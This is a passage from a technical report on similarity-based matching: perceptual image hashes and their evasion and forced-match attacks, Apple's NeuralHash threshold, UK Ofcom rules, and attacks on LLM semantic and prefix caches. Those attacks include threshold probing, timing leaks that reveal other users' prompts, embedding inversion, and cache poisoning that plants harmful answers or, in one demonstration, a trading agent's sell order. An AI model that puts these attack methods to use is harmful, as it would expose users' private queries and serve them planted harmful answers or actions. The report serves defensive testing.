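| PDQ | 49.5% | 0.0% | 14% |
| DINOv2-S | 61.2% | 0.0% | 44% |
| SSCD | 71.2% | 0.7% | 64% |

The methods that found more altered copies also matched more reworked versions. Whether those matches are errors depends on what the list is for. A recoloured copy of an illegal picture is probably still illegal, but a picture of a phone case in another colour shows a different product.

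Near-copies affected the results more than the choice of method did. Before scoring, the researchers removed 6,015 apparent duplicates from the pictures they had added to enlarge the list, and 486 from the unrelated pictures. When they left the duplicates in and counted them as different items, PDQ's detection rate fell from 49.5% to 21.4%, because the threshold had to be strict enough to reject near-copies. The other leading methods fell to similar levels. For a list of illegal pictures, the figures with duplicates removed are the better guide, since most near-copies of an entry should match.

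Applying a threshold lowers detection more for some methods than for others. DINOv2-S ranked the right original first for 88% of altered copies, but only 61% also passed the threshold. For PDQ, the figures were 58% and 49.5%. Reducing DINOv2-S embeddings to 256 bits with random hyperplanes lowered detection to 51.9%, so at equal length the learned code detected only slightly more copies than PDQ. Very short codes did worse, and at a p of 10⁻⁸ some 64-bit hashes had no usable threshold because even identical codes occurred too often by chance.

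A shared list also requires that the same file get the same code on every machine. PDQ passed a test of this with 200 files on two types of processor. With the older Marr–Hildreth hash, 23 of the files got codes that differed too much between the two machines to match.

### Apple's count of matches

Apple announced in August 2021 that it would check photographs as they were uploaded from a user's device to iCloud, its online storage service. The device would compute each picture's NeuralHash code. The code would then be compared with an encrypted list using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the entries two lists share. A single match would reveal nothing to Apple. As Jain and colleagues explain, the system could decrypt the matched pictures only when an account reached a preset number of matches. Apple put that number at about 30. A person would then review the pictures.

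Suppose that an account holds 10,000 photographs and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching something by accident. The expected number of accidental matches, λ (lambda), is then 1. If the accidents are independent, the probability of exactly k matches is approximately

P(k matches) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

Adding up the probabilities for 30 or more matches shows how well the count protects an innocent user.

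| Accidental matches expected in the account | Chance of at least 1 | Chance of at least 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | about 1 in 10³³ |
| 10 | over 99.9% | about 1 in 4 million |
| 30 | almost certain | 52% |

Requiring 30 matches before review works very well when accidental matches are rare, but not when the hash often matches harmless pictures. If 9.5% of harmless pictures matched, an account with 1,000 of them would have 95 accidental matches on average and would almost certainly reach 30. Accidental matches within one account may also be related, because photographs taken in quick succession have similar codes. If one matches by accident, several others may too. The requirement also meant that an account with 29 known illegal pictures would not have reached review.

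The calculation doesn't apply when someone makes the matches on purpose. Struppek and colleagues used the codes of 20,580 dog photographs as a stand-in for the secret list. With full access to NeuralHash, they altered 10,000 unrelated pictures and gave 90.8% of them the same code as a dog photograph, often with little visible change. They aimed each picture at the nearest code on the list, so the result doesn't show that any picture can match any chosen entry. But someone who can make one harmless picture match can make thirty, and then only has to get them into another person's account. A reviewer should recognise the pictures as harmless, but the system would already have decrypted them. Large numbers of them could also overwhelm the reviewers.

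Apple withdrew the design after strong criticism. Hawkes and colleagues report that much of the criticism concerned the secret list, because Apple or NCMEC could add other pictures to it under government pressure. Researchers also showed that a designer could hide a second purpose, such as face recognition, in the hash. In August 2023, Apple said it could not have built the system without endangering its users' security and privacy.

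### Why the attack studies disagree

Jain and colleagues tried to alter listed pictures so that they no longer matched but still looked much the same, and succeeded with more than 99.9% of them. They tested PDQ and several simpler hashes, but not PhotoDNA or NeuralHash. The hashes of the altered pictures varied widely, so adding some altered copies to the list would not catch the rest.

A looser threshold makes escape harder, but it raises p for every entry on the list. Jain and colleagues estimate that thresholds loose enough to resist their attack would probably flag more than a billion pictures a day, nearly all of them harmless. That estimate is for messaging services with billions of users. A smaller service would have fewer false alarms but the same rate.

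Madden and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2024, describing all three major hashes as notably robust. In their tests, PDQ resisted at least 99% of escape attempts, but the most effective attack succeeded on 28% of pictures with NeuralHash and 92% with PhotoDNA.

| Study | Attacker's aim | Attacker's access | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Escape a match | Sees codes and has unlimited tries | Over 99.9% |
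| Struppek and colleagues | Force a match with NeuralHash | Has the whole model | 90.8% |
| Madden and colleagues | Escape a match | Sees codes and has up to 5,000 tries per picture | PDQ 1%, NeuralHash 28%, PhotoDNA 92% |
| Kazempourradi and colleagues | Escape a PDQ match | Knows how the hash works | 22% to 97%, depending on how much distortion is allowed |

Much of the disagreement over PDQ comes from how many tries the attacker is assumed to get. Madden and colleagues note that the attack by Jain and colleagues succeeded on 73% of pictures under a similar limit on distortion, but used up to eight million tries. The realistic number depends on where the hash runs. If it runs on the user's own device, as Apple planned, an attacker can test as many pictures as time allows. If it runs only on the company's servers, the company can limit the number of tries and keep the codes private.

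The studies also define a successful attack differently. Madden and colleagues count an escape only if at least 30% of the hash bits change, because most pairs of unrelated pictures differ by more than that. For PDQ, that is 77 bits, but under the usual rule a picture stops matching at 32. A picture whose hash changed by 50 bits would therefore escape a real PDQ trigger but count as a failed attack in their study, so the 1% figure understates how often PDQ would miss an altered picture.

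For PhotoDNA, the same measure may exaggerate the danger, because it counts differing bits while PhotoDNA's code consists of numbers. Changing a number by one, from 127 to 128, flips all eight of its bits. Some of the 92% might therefore still match under a rule that measures numerical distance.

Madden and colleagues leave out attackers with full access, arguing that companies keep their hashes secret. This is reasonable for a hash that runs only on a server, but not for PDQ, which is open source, or the first version of NeuralHash, which researchers have already extracted. Builders who use either should plan for an attacker who knows exactly how the code works. Matching against a list can still catch people who share known pictures without trying to disguise them.

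Madden and colleagues suggest flipping a random tenth of the bits in each code to confuse attackers. This cut the success rate of the most effective attack on PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%. In PDQ, a tenth of the code is about 26 bits, and two codes can differ by at most 31 bits and still match. Many ordinary copies would therefore fail to match unless the operator raised that limit and accepted more false matches.

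### What a stored code reveals

Platforms often describe image hashes as irreversible. For example, the website of NCMEC's service Take It Down says that nobody can recreate a picture from its hash. The service lets people report sexual pictures of themselves taken before they turned 18. The picture stays on the person's device, which computes a PDQ hash and sends only that. The service received 89,000 hashes in 2023.

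Hawkes and colleagues tested this claim with celebrity portraits. They used a 2015 graphics processor to train an image generator on just 1,000 portraits and their codes, then gave it the codes of other portraits. For PDQ, PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and a simpler hash, the generated faces often had the right hair colour, hair length and face shape. The researchers conclude that services should protect the codes almost as carefully as the pictures.

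Madden and colleagues disagree. Their own generator failed to reconstruct a varied collection of photographs from their hashes. It had some success with portraits, but only from PhotoDNA hashes, and the people in the results were unrecognisable. They point out that portraits in such collections have much the same layout, so a generator trained on them can draw a plausible face using little information from the hash. A realistic result may therefore not reveal much about the original.

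A better test is whether the generated picture identifies its original among many others. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran this test on 5,000 product photographs, where a random guess would be right 0.02% of the time. Pictures generated from PDQ codes identified the original 0.2% of the time, and those from DINOv2-S embeddings 1.7%. A PDQ code therefore reveals some information about its picture, but seldom enough to identify it.

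There are good reasons to protect stored codes even if nobody can recreate the pictures from them. Anyone who has a stored code and a copy of the picture can compute the picture's code and compare the two, which could reveal that a particular person had reported the picture. A code can also indicate what kind of thing a picture shows. Struppek and colleagues trained a program to predict this from NeuralHash codes, and according to Hawkes and colleagues, it was right up to 52% of the time in some categories.

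Choosing the random hyperplanes with a secret key can help. When Kazempourradi and colleagues did this for DINOv2-S, a generator trained with the wrong key did no better than chance. A key is less useful for a list that many companies share, because each company needs it to compute matching codes.

### What the UK's rules require

The UK regulator Ofcom writes codes of practice under the Online Safety Act 2023, which recommend ways for companies to meet their legal duties. Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse*, published on 18 May 2026, recommends hash matching to find intimate pictures shared without consent. Ofcom wants services to use a list at least as good as that of StopNCII.org, the leading database of such pictures.

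The detailed wording is in Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), which went before Parliament in June. Ofcom expected the measure to come into force in autumn 2026, subject to the parliamentary process. The measure covers large services with a medium or high risk of intimate image abuse. It also covers smaller high-risk services if they are mainly for pornography, offer file storage or sharing, or have more than 700,000 monthly UK users. It applies to content that users share publicly, so it doesn't require services to scan private messages.

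The draft sets no maximum error rate. Under it, each service should strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall", taking into account the risk of harm, the share of matches that are false and how well the service catches its mistakes. The service must record its reasons in writing and review the balance at least every six months. The false match rate rises with the number of entries on the list, so the review should include a new estimate of that rate whenever the list has grown substantially.

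The draft also distinguishes verified hashes, where someone had established that the picture was intimate image abuse by the time the hash entered the database, from unverified ones. The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the service must review it. This offers some protection against people who add hashes of harmless pictures to the list. After that, the service may remove further matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the technology. But a correct first match doesn't rule out an accidental one later, so the draft requires moderators to check an appropriate proportion of matches.

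If a reviewer finds that a matched upload is harmless, the draft doesn't always require the service to remove the hash from the list. For perceptual hashes, the finding counts against the listed hash only if the upload's hash is identical to it. This is sensible because a harmless upload may nearly match a correctly listed picture by accident.

Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced a wider package on 16 November. According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the package extends hash matching for known child sexual abuse material to more services, including pornography sites. LBC's *Users who generate, upload or share child sexual abuse material* adds that relevant services must use the same methods to find known terrorist content. Ofcom expects the new duties to take effect from early 2027, subject to parliamentary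 approval.

The package also requires all file-sharing services and the largest social media platforms to use automated tools to find previously unknown abuse material. A list of known pictures can't do this, so these services will need tools that judge what a picture shows. Such tools make different mistakes from perceptual hashes, so a low false match rate on a hash list isn't evidence that they are accurate.

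## Testing what an attacker can learn by sending queries

Error rates measured on ordinary traffic don't apply to an adaptive attacker, who chooses each query based on earlier responses. The attacker might try to learn how far to reword a forbidden message before a block list lets it pass, or which questions from other customers are stored in the bank's cache. The builder can test for both before release by sending queries from an ordinary account and recording everything that comes back.

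| What the attacker sees | Example | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The action | A block list refuses a message | Whether the similarity reached the threshold |
| A score | The reply includes "similarity: 0.87" | How close the message came, and whether an edit brought it closer |
| The response time | An answer arrives at once instead of after two seconds | Whether the cache already held a similar question |

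An operator can hide the score and disguise the response time, but users will nearly always see whether the trigger acted.

### Finding the threshold from yes-or-no answers

Suppose an attacker can produce inputs at any chosen similarity to a reference example and knows only that the threshold τ lies between 0 and 1. Querying with an input at similarity 0.5 reveals which half of the range contains τ, and querying at the middle of that half halves the range again. After q queries the range is 1/2^q wide, so seven queries narrow it to 1/128, which is less than 0.01. If τ is 0.85, the range after seven queries is about 0.844 to 0.852.

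Real text makes the search less precise because it changes in steps. Replacing one word might move a cosine from 0.95 to 0.88, and there may be no sensible wording that scores in between. An attacker without the embedding model also has to estimate these cosines with a surrogate, a model of their own used in place of the hidden one. The estimates may be far off because embedding models score the same messages on very different scales.

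However, the attacker can find a boundary without knowing the cosines. Suppose the filter blocks a message but passes a harmless version with 16 words changed. The attacker can test a version with half of the changes, then keep halving the range in which the decision flips. Four queries are enough to find a single word that flips it. The attacker needs only one such word, though there may be others, because the similarity may rise and fall as changes are added.

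Searching a cache is harder in one respect, because a later probe may match the attacker's own earlier one.

### Forcing LSH to miss a near neighbour

Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) usually guarantees that a query close to a stored item will fail to return a match with probability at most δ. This guarantee covers only queries chosen without regard to earlier answers. *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* (Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler, 2024) shows that an attacker who uses earlier answers to choose new queries can find such a failure much faster than by trying queries at random.

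The attack targets a form of LSH in which the stored items are strings of d bits and each table reads a random selection of bit positions. A query matches an item in a table if the two strings agree at all of that table's positions. The structure should find an item within Hamming distance r of the query, and it never returns one further away than cr, where c is greater than 1. The attacker knows the stored strings and the settings but not which positions the tables read.

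The attack starts from a query close to a stored string z. Suppose the query matches z in three tables, which read positions 2 and 7, positions 7 and 11, and positions 4 and 9. The attacker flips bits 9, 3, 2 and 7 of the query in turn, and the structure stops returning z after the last flip. Every table that still matched before that flip must therefore read bit 7. The attacker restores the original query and flips only bit 7, which breaks two of the three matches and moves the query one bit further from z. A second round finds bit 4 or bit 9, and flipping it breaks the third match. The final query differs from z in only two more bits than the original did, but it no longer matches z in any table.

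This is a false negative if the final query is still within r of z. (Kapralov and colleagues once call it a "false positive" in their introduction, but their formal definition uses "false negative".)

The proof requires z to be isolated, meaning that every other stored string is at least 2cr away. Otherwise the structure might return a different string and confuse the search. With n stored strings and a parameter λ that sets the number of tables, the theorem also requires

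28 ln³ n ≤ r ≤ d / (28 ln n)

1 + (80 + 16 ln(λ + 1)) / ln n ≤ c ≤ ln n

λ ≤ min(r / ln n, n^(1/8)) / (8e²) − 1

Under these conditions, the attack succeeds with probability at least 1/4 − 1/n. It uses on the order of λ log(cr) queries, because the attacker can find the decisive bit in each round by repeatedly halving the sequence of flips. The failure probability δ shrinks exponentially as λ grows, so the number of queries is proportional to log(1/δ). A random search would need about 1/δ queries. If an operator adds enough tables to reduce δ from one in a thousand to one in a million, the adaptive attacker needs only twice as many queries, while a random search needs a thousand times as many.

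No practical store meets the theorem's conditions. The last condition allows a positive λ only if n exceeds about 1.5 × 10¹⁴, and the first condition then requires strings of nearly 900 million bits. Evidence about real systems must come from the experiments, which used at most 10,000 strings. The attack often worked on random data outside the theorem's conditions. A wider comparison included datasets of handwritten digits and records of website visits. On most of the datasets in that comparison, the attack reliably forced a miss only at distances well beyond r, where a match isn't guaranteed.

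The attack also requires control over individual bits, which someone typing a message to a bank doesn't have. It is more relevant when a user's device computes the code and sends it to the service. Even so, a miss rate measured on random pairs doesn't show how easily an attacker could find a miss. A builder who relies on LSH for a block list should therefore also test it with an adaptive search. Some structures have been proven safe against chosen inputs, but they have drawbacks.

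### What response times reveal about other users

If customers share a semantic cache, a customer who gets an answer in milliseconds instead of seconds can guess that another customer has asked something similar.

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, tested how much an attacker could learn from response times. They ran GPTCache locally with its default similarity threshold of 0.8. In each round, a simulated victim asked for help planning a meeting about a named patient with a particular medical condition, and sent four other requests. The attacker knew what kind of request to expect and used these times to judge whether the victim had paired that name with that condition.

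| The victim's request | Attacker reports a match after one probe | After five probes |
|---|---|---|
| Right name and right condition | 81.4% | 95.4% |
| Right name, different condition | 11.6% | 15.2% |
| Right condition, different name | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Unrelated | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Song and colleagues report an average false positive rate of 5.6% for five probes, but half of the requests in that average were unrelated and easy to rule out. The 15.2% rate matters more to an attacker who wants to learn a particular person's condition. If the attacker knows that a request about Alice concerned one of ten equally likely conditions and tests one of them, a reported match would be right about 41% of the time, which is a strong clue but not proof.

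The attacker also had to clear the cache between rounds, which took 1,000 unrelated requests and would be harder on a service that limits queries. But the timing difference doesn't depend on running the language model locally. *InputSnatch* (2024) also found that hits and misses in GPTCache were easy to tell apart when the model was GPT-4o-mini, running on OpenAI's servers.

Language model providers use another kind of cache, called a prefix cache, which reuses a model's intermediate computations when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. It requires an exact match, so it isn't a similarity trigger, but it leaks information in the same way and may operate behind one. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They compared response times for 250 prompts that should match an earlier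 prompt and 250 that shouldn't, each made of 5,000 random letters. They detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of them one customer's prompt sped up the response to another's. At least five providers made changes after hearing of the results.

The same timings indicated that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small processes text from left to right, as chat models do, a detail OpenAI hadn't disclosed. This helps a little in choosing a surrogate model.

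Gu and colleagues couldn't reconstruct anyone's prompt, because an attacker has to guess each next token correctly and one more matching token changes the response time very little. Song and colleagues recovered parts of hidden prompts on a local server, using about 111 queries per recovered token. Gu and colleagues considered an earlier version of that attack an unlikely threat in practice, because it avoided network delays and relied on knowing what kind of prompt to expect.

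Whole documents are easier to detect because a match saves much more computation. Song and colleagues built a summarising application on DeepSeek's commercial service. By timing responses, one user could test a prepared list of documents and identify 89% of those another user had uploaded, with a false positive rate of 5%. The documents had roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens. Gu and colleagues, who used prompts of 5,000 tokens, couldn't detect DeepSeek's cache from response times.

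DeepSeek keeps a separate cache for each user, but in this case the user was the developer's account, which everyone using the application shared. A bank that runs its chatbot through a single account could expose its customers in the same way, even if its own semantic cache is safe.

The studies differ on how much the language model's size matters. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, found that one prefix-cache attack succeeded 92.4% of the time against a model with 14 billion parameters and 6.2% of the time against one with 1.8 billion. Gu and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and detection on one commercial service, though they were detecting much longer matches. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) concludes that prompt length, model size, server load and hardware together determine how strong the leak is. A builder therefore has to measure the leak on the system that customers will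 use.

### Recovering text from embeddings

An attacker who obtains the stored embeddings may be able to reconstruct the questions behind them. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) explains how Vec2Text, a method from 2023, does this with two language models of 220 million parameters each. The first model turns the stolen embedding into a rough guess at the text, and the program embeds that guess. The second model receives the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a better guess. The correction repeats until the cosine similarity between the guess's embedding and the stolen one stops improving.

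Attackers need the embedding and the ability to embed new texts with the same model. They don't need the model's weights, so the method can also work on embeddings from commercial services, and the 2026 study extends it to newer ones. According to *ctELM* (2026), Vec2Text can accurately recover short texts if it makes enough corrections. Most questions from the bank's customers are short. Recovery should be harder for long texts, because a fixed number of values has to represent more words.

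If a trigger displays exact similarity scores, an attacker might be able to work out its stored embeddings. Suppose a stored embedding has length 1 and consists of two unknown numbers, (x, y). If a query with the embedding (1, 0) scores 0.6, then x is 0.6, and if (0, 1) scores 0.8, then y is 0.8. Real queries have less convenient embeddings, but each exact score still gives one linear equation. An attacker who can compute the queries' embeddings could therefore recover all 1,536 numbers of a text-embedding-3-small embedding from 1,536 suitable queries. Rounded scores make the result less accurate, and if the trigger reports only its best match, the scores may come from different reference examples. Returning only yes or no, without scores, prevents this calculation.

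*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) considers adding random noise to embeddings as a defence, but noise also makes a trigger less accurate. In a space with many dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to the embedding. Noise half as long as the embedding would therefore reduce the cosine between a text and its noisy copy from 1 to about 1/√1.25, or 0.89. A cache with a threshold of 0.90 would then miss even exact repeats. Restricting access to the embeddings does not reduce accuracy, and they deserve at least as much protection as stored image hashes, which can also reveal something about their originals.

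### Detecting users who probe the trigger

An attacker searching for the boundary tends to send similar queries, with the last few differing by only a word or two. Some detectors therefore compare each query with the user's recent ones and raise an alarm if too many are alike. Blacklight is a well-known detector of this kind for image classifiers.

Such a detector is also a similarity trigger, with the user's earlier queries as its reference examples, and it makes both kinds of error. It may flag a customer who gets a wrong answer about Zelle and rewords the question five times, and it may miss an attacker who spreads the same five queries over several accounts. Since seven answers can be enough to find a threshold, the detector has to act before it has seen a long series of queries.

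Attackers are rare, so most of the users a detector flags may be innocent even if its error rates are low. A short delay or a closer look is therefore more suitable than closing the account. Adaptive attackers have defeated published detectors of this kind, so a builder shouldn't rely on one as the only defence.

Yan and Zhang's detector for semantic caches looks for users who raise many new topics quickly. Someone spying on other users has to try many names or medical conditions in a short time, while an ordinary user usually rewords one question. The detector counts a query as a new topic unless its cosine similarity with an earlier topic is above 0.80, and each new topic adds to a risk score. When the score passes a limit, the service delays cached answers so that they take as long as new ones.

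Yan and Zhang tested the defence on 40 medical topics with three language models. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

| Attacker's task | Success by guessing | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell whether someone asked about a given topic | 50% | 99.2% | 47% to 54% |
| Pick the topic from 10 candidates | 10% | 96% to 99% | 4% to 13% |
| Pick the topic from all 40 | 2.5% | 54% to 62% | 1% to 3% |

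The defence didn't delay any ordinary requests in these tests, but it may do so in real use. Rewordings of the same question had an average cosine similarity of 0.835, only slightly above the threshold, so several distant rewordings could count as new topics. An attacker who waits between queries might also escape notice, because the risk score halves in about 34 seconds if no new topic arrives. Waiting is risky when attacking a prefix cache, because the server may soon delete the victim's data to free memory, but a semantic cache can keep its answers much longer.

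### What to measure and withhold

Users rarely need to see similarity scores, so the operator should keep them in private logs. Scores hidden from the screen can still reach an attacker if the reply includes them in an error message or a technical field. More than half of the services that Gu and colleagues tested returned the server's own timing measurements, often in undocumented fields, which gave outsiders response times without network noise.

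To test for a timing leak, the builder can time hits and misses from outside the system, in random order and under both light and heavy load. A simple classifier then tries to tell them apart. Yan and Zhang convert its accuracy, averaged over hits and misses, into an advantage:

advantage = 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 50% gives an advantage of zero, and 52.5% gives 0.05. A small advantage can still matter if the attacker can repeat the measurement. With R independent measurements, the advantage is at most 1 − (1 − a)^R, where a is the advantage from a single measurement. For a = 0.05 and 20 measurements, the bound is 0.64.

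Delaying hits so that they take as long as misses can close the leak. The delays must vary like natural response times, because a fixed delay would stand out. The operator still avoids generating a new answer, but customers lose the faster response. Delaying hits only during a suspected attack reduces that loss. In Yan and Zhang's test of a prefix cache, an ordinary request for sensitive text took 150 milliseconds and one during an attack took 418. Delaying every sensitive request would have made ordinary users wait 417 milliseconds. Even with delays, the wording of an answer can reveal a hit, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues assume that attackers will look for repeated answers as well as fast ones.

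Gu and colleagues recommend giving each user a separate cache, which prevents leaks between users. That works for prefix caches if users seldom share long openings, but it would defeat much of the purpose of the bank's semantic cache, which is to answer many customers from one stored question. The bank could instead share only the answers that its staff loaded in advance, because a match with one of those reveals nothing about other customers. Answers saved from a customer's own questions would stay private to that customer.

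Another option is to replace names, phone numbers and similar details with placeholders before comparing questions. Song and colleagues found that this added about 6 milliseconds to a cache hit that took 140. They didn't test whether the attack still worked, and their list of details to replace didn't include medical conditions.

Query limits help against attacks that need many queries, such as recovering an embedding from 1,536 scores or clearing a cache with 1,000 requests, but they are little help against a boundary search that takes seven queries. The builder should record how many queries each test attack needed and compare it with how many an ordinary customer sends in a day. If the attack needs fewer, the operator should assume that attackers can find the boundary.

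## Testing for forced matches between unlike inputs

An attacker who finds a trigger's boundary can also build an input that falls inside it but means something quite different from the reference example. Such an input can put a harmful answer into a shared cache. Suppose someone sends the bank's chatbot a request that makes the language model write a harmful answer, and words the request so that its embedding is close to that of "How do I cancel a Zelle payment?" The cache saves the answer with the request's embedding. The next customer who asks how to cancel a Zelle payment receives the attacker's answer, which might include a fraudster's telephone number.

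### What follows from the matching rule

Zhang, Liu and colleagues trace the problem to a conflict between locality and collision resistance. Locality means similar inputs get equal or nearby codes. Collision resistance means nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same code. A trigger that recognises rewordings needs locality, so it can't be collision-resistant, because two rewordings with the same code are a cryptographic collision.

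However, the operator wants those collisions, and locality alone doesn't guarantee that a scam can match a question about Zelle. If every stored question's acceptance region contained exactly the queries its answer would serve, the trigger would recognise every rewording and an attacker would have no wrong match to find. The same study's lower bound on wrong hits doesn't rule out such a cache, because the bound is zero in that case.

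Giving up locality doesn't guarantee collision resistance either. vLLM, a program for running language models, has a prefix cache that requires exact matches, but it identified text with a fast hash function not designed to withstand attack. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found colliding inputs in about 30 minutes on two processor cores, and these inputs then hit the cache every time. vLLM's developers have since fixed the weakness.

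Locality helps an attacker search. An attacker who has a suitable embedding model can see that one wording has a cosine similarity of 0.74 and another 0.77, and keep the better one. A cryptographic hash doesn't allow this, because a near miss looks no different from a random guess.

The search's success depends on the models. The table uses invented figures to illustrate an attacker adding more and more misleading content to a stored question.

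| Text | Cosine with the stored question | Language model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The stored question | 1.00 | Correct |
| A little misleading content added | 0.93 | Correct |
| More added | 0.86 | Harmful |
| Still more added | 0.76 | Harmful |

The third text is a forced match at a threshold of 0.80, but none of these texts is at 0.90. The matching rule ensures only that a text with a cosine below the threshold falls outside the region. Whether the answer turns harmful before the cosine drops that far depends on the embedding model and the language model, so a builder has to test this, and retest after changing either model.

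### CacheAttack

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested for forced matches with CacheAttack, which they presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Their attacker is an outsider who cannot see the embedding model or the store. The cache serves many users, and the attacker may target any question. An automated search, limited to 1,000 steps, uses a surrogate embedding model to find text that, when added to a harmful request, moves the embedding of the whole towards that of the victim's question.

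CacheAttack has two variants. The direct variant tries every candidate on the target service. This is slow because each trial leaves a cache entry that, until it expires, can interfere with the next trial. The extra queries may also attract attention. The surrogate-checked variant tries candidates on the attacker's own model first and sends only the promising ones to the service.

The researchers used 50 ordinary search queries from a public collection as the victims' questions. They took the harmful requests from a set of 4,185 that they had generated with GPT-5.2. Their baseline was a genetic search, which makes random changes to a text and keeps the versions that score best. The table gives the hit rate, which is the share of victims' questions that matched a planted entry. The hit rate was zero in every case without an attack.

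| Cache | Genetic search | Direct variant | Surrogate-checked variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTCache, cosine threshold of 0.8 | 36.2% | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| Cache of intermediate computations, equal LSH codes | 34.0% | 85.8% | 80.4% |
| AWS Bedrock | 12.4% | 80.6% | 78.2% |
| Azure | 15.2% | 88.3% | 86.7% |

Requiring equal codes gave almost no protection compared with the cosine rule. In GPTCache, the direct variant produced the injected behaviour in responses to 81.1% of the victims' questions, and the surrogate-checked variant did so for 77.1%. About 93% of the matches led to such a response, and the language model's own safeguards stopped few of the rest. The surrogate-checked variant's hit rate varied little across five language models, from 81.0% to 84.6%.

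These percentages are less precise than they look. The study doesn't state how often it tried each of the fifty questions, but it must have repeated at least some, because one trial each could produce only multiples of 2%. If each question is counted as a single trial, a hit rate of 86.9% is compatible with a true rate of about 75% to 94% (at 95% confidence). The difference between the two variants may therefore be due to chance, but the lead over genetic search is far too large for chance to explain.

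The choice of models also favoured the attacker. The GPTCache test used e5-small-v2 in the cache and bge-small-en-v1.5 as the surrogate. In a separate test of four embedding models, attacks transferred best with this combination.

| Model in the target cache | Surrogate: MiniLM | Surrogate: GTE | Surrogate: E5 | Surrogate: BGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 93.4% | 80.1% | 55.9% | 50.7% |
| GTE | 78.6% | 92.1% | 60.4% | 56.1% |
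| E5 | 54.2% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 86.9% |
| BGE | 49.8% | 52.6% | 81.7% | 93.1% |

When the surrogate and the target were the same embedding model, hit rates ranged from 92.1% to 94.0%. Between different models, they ranged from 49.8% to 86.9%, averaging 64%. MiniLM and GTE worked well as surrogates for each other, as did E5 and BGE, but attacks transferred between the two pairs only 50% to 60% of the time. Keeping the embedding model secret therefore helps somewhat, but even the worst surrogate worked about half of the time.

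A threshold of 0.8 was also lenient for an e5 model, though raising it as far as 0.90 lowered the hit rate only gradually.

### When the stored answer is an action

Some caches store the actions of an agent, a program in which a language model chooses and uses tools. Zhang, Liu and colleagues built a test from a public benchmark of tool choice. Without an attack, their agent chose the right tool 93.2% of the time and returned the right result 87.0% of the time. With planted entries in a cosine-based cache, these figures fell to 8.7% and 3.2%. (The paper's formulas define the figures under attack as the rates at which the agent chose the attacker's tool and returned the attacker's result, but the numbers make sense only as rates of correct behaviour.)

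A further demonstration used a trading agent with a semantic cache, GPTCache. Without an attack, when a user asked for investment advice based on recent news, the agent answered cautiously and placed no order. In the attack, the attacker got the agent to produce a response that included an order to sell 5,000 shares of one company, and the cache stored it. Another user then asked a harmless question about market news. The question matched the planted entry, so the cache returned the stored response without calling the language model, and the order went through on that user's account.

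This was one demonstration, so it gives no success rate. The loss also depended on a design choice unrelated to embeddings, because the cache stored an order and repeated it for anyone whose input matched the entry. If the cache had stored only text, the second user would have received bad advice but kept the shares until acting on it.

### Poisoned entries in ordinary language

An attacker may not need an optimised search to poison the answer to a known question. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, used readable requests that combined the victim's question with content to steer the answer. In one example, a parent asks whether a child can have aspirin and gets a reassuring but dangerous reply.

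The embedding of such a request stays close to the question because the question is still in it. As a rough approximation, suppose that the embedding of a combined text is the average of its two parts' embeddings, each of length 1. If the cosine between the parts is c, the cosine between the combined text and the question is

√((1 + c)/2)

Suppose the added content has little to do with the question, with a cosine of c = 0.2 between them. If both count equally in the combined text's embedding, the cosine between the question and the combined text is still 0.77. If the question counts twice as much as the added content, it rises to 0.91. Wu, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 0.87 when they knew nothing about the embedding model and 0.94 when they had full access to it.

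GPTCache and three commercial services were each attacked 500 times, with 1,000 other questions already in the cache. An attack succeeded only if the victim's question returned the attacker's answer. The table shows the results for an attacker without access to the embedding model beside the hit rates of CacheAttack's surrogate-checked variant.

| Service | Ordinary language, wrong answers delivered | CacheAttack, matches |
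|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | 85% | 83.1% |
| AWS Bedrock | 81% | 78.2% |
| Azure | 89% | 86.7% |
| Alibaba | 87% | Not tested |

The two studies used different questions and sometimes different embedding models, so small differences in the table mean little. But plain language did at least as well as CacheAttack, even though its figures count delivered answers, while CacheAttack's figures count only matches. GPTCache also used a second model to check each candidate match in this test, and most poisoned entries passed. A third study, by Wu, Ying and colleagues, reached a 75% hit rate on GPTCache with the same threshold of 0.8. Three research groups have therefore forced matches in GPTCache at high rates.

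The optimised search is more useful to an attacker whose request can't plausibly contain the victim's question. The plain-language entries resemble an error in ordinary traffic, where a query with an added constraint matches a question without it, except that here the attacker chooses the addition.

Poisoned entries also affected customers who worded the question differently. Wu, Wang and colleagues generated 20 rewordings of each of 20 target questions, and 95.7% of the rewordings returned the poisoned answer. Only 70.0% did so when the entries were tuned to the embedding model. The tuning had moved these entries closer to the exact target question, which made them less likely to match other wordings.

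Genuine entries offer some protection because the cache returns the nearest match. The attack succeeded less often when the other stored questions were more similar to the target, but the number of stored questions made little difference. For the bank, this is another reason to load the cache with checked answers to common questions. Raising the threshold helped only above 0.95, where the attack's success rate dropped sharply, but a threshold that strict would also reject many valid matches.

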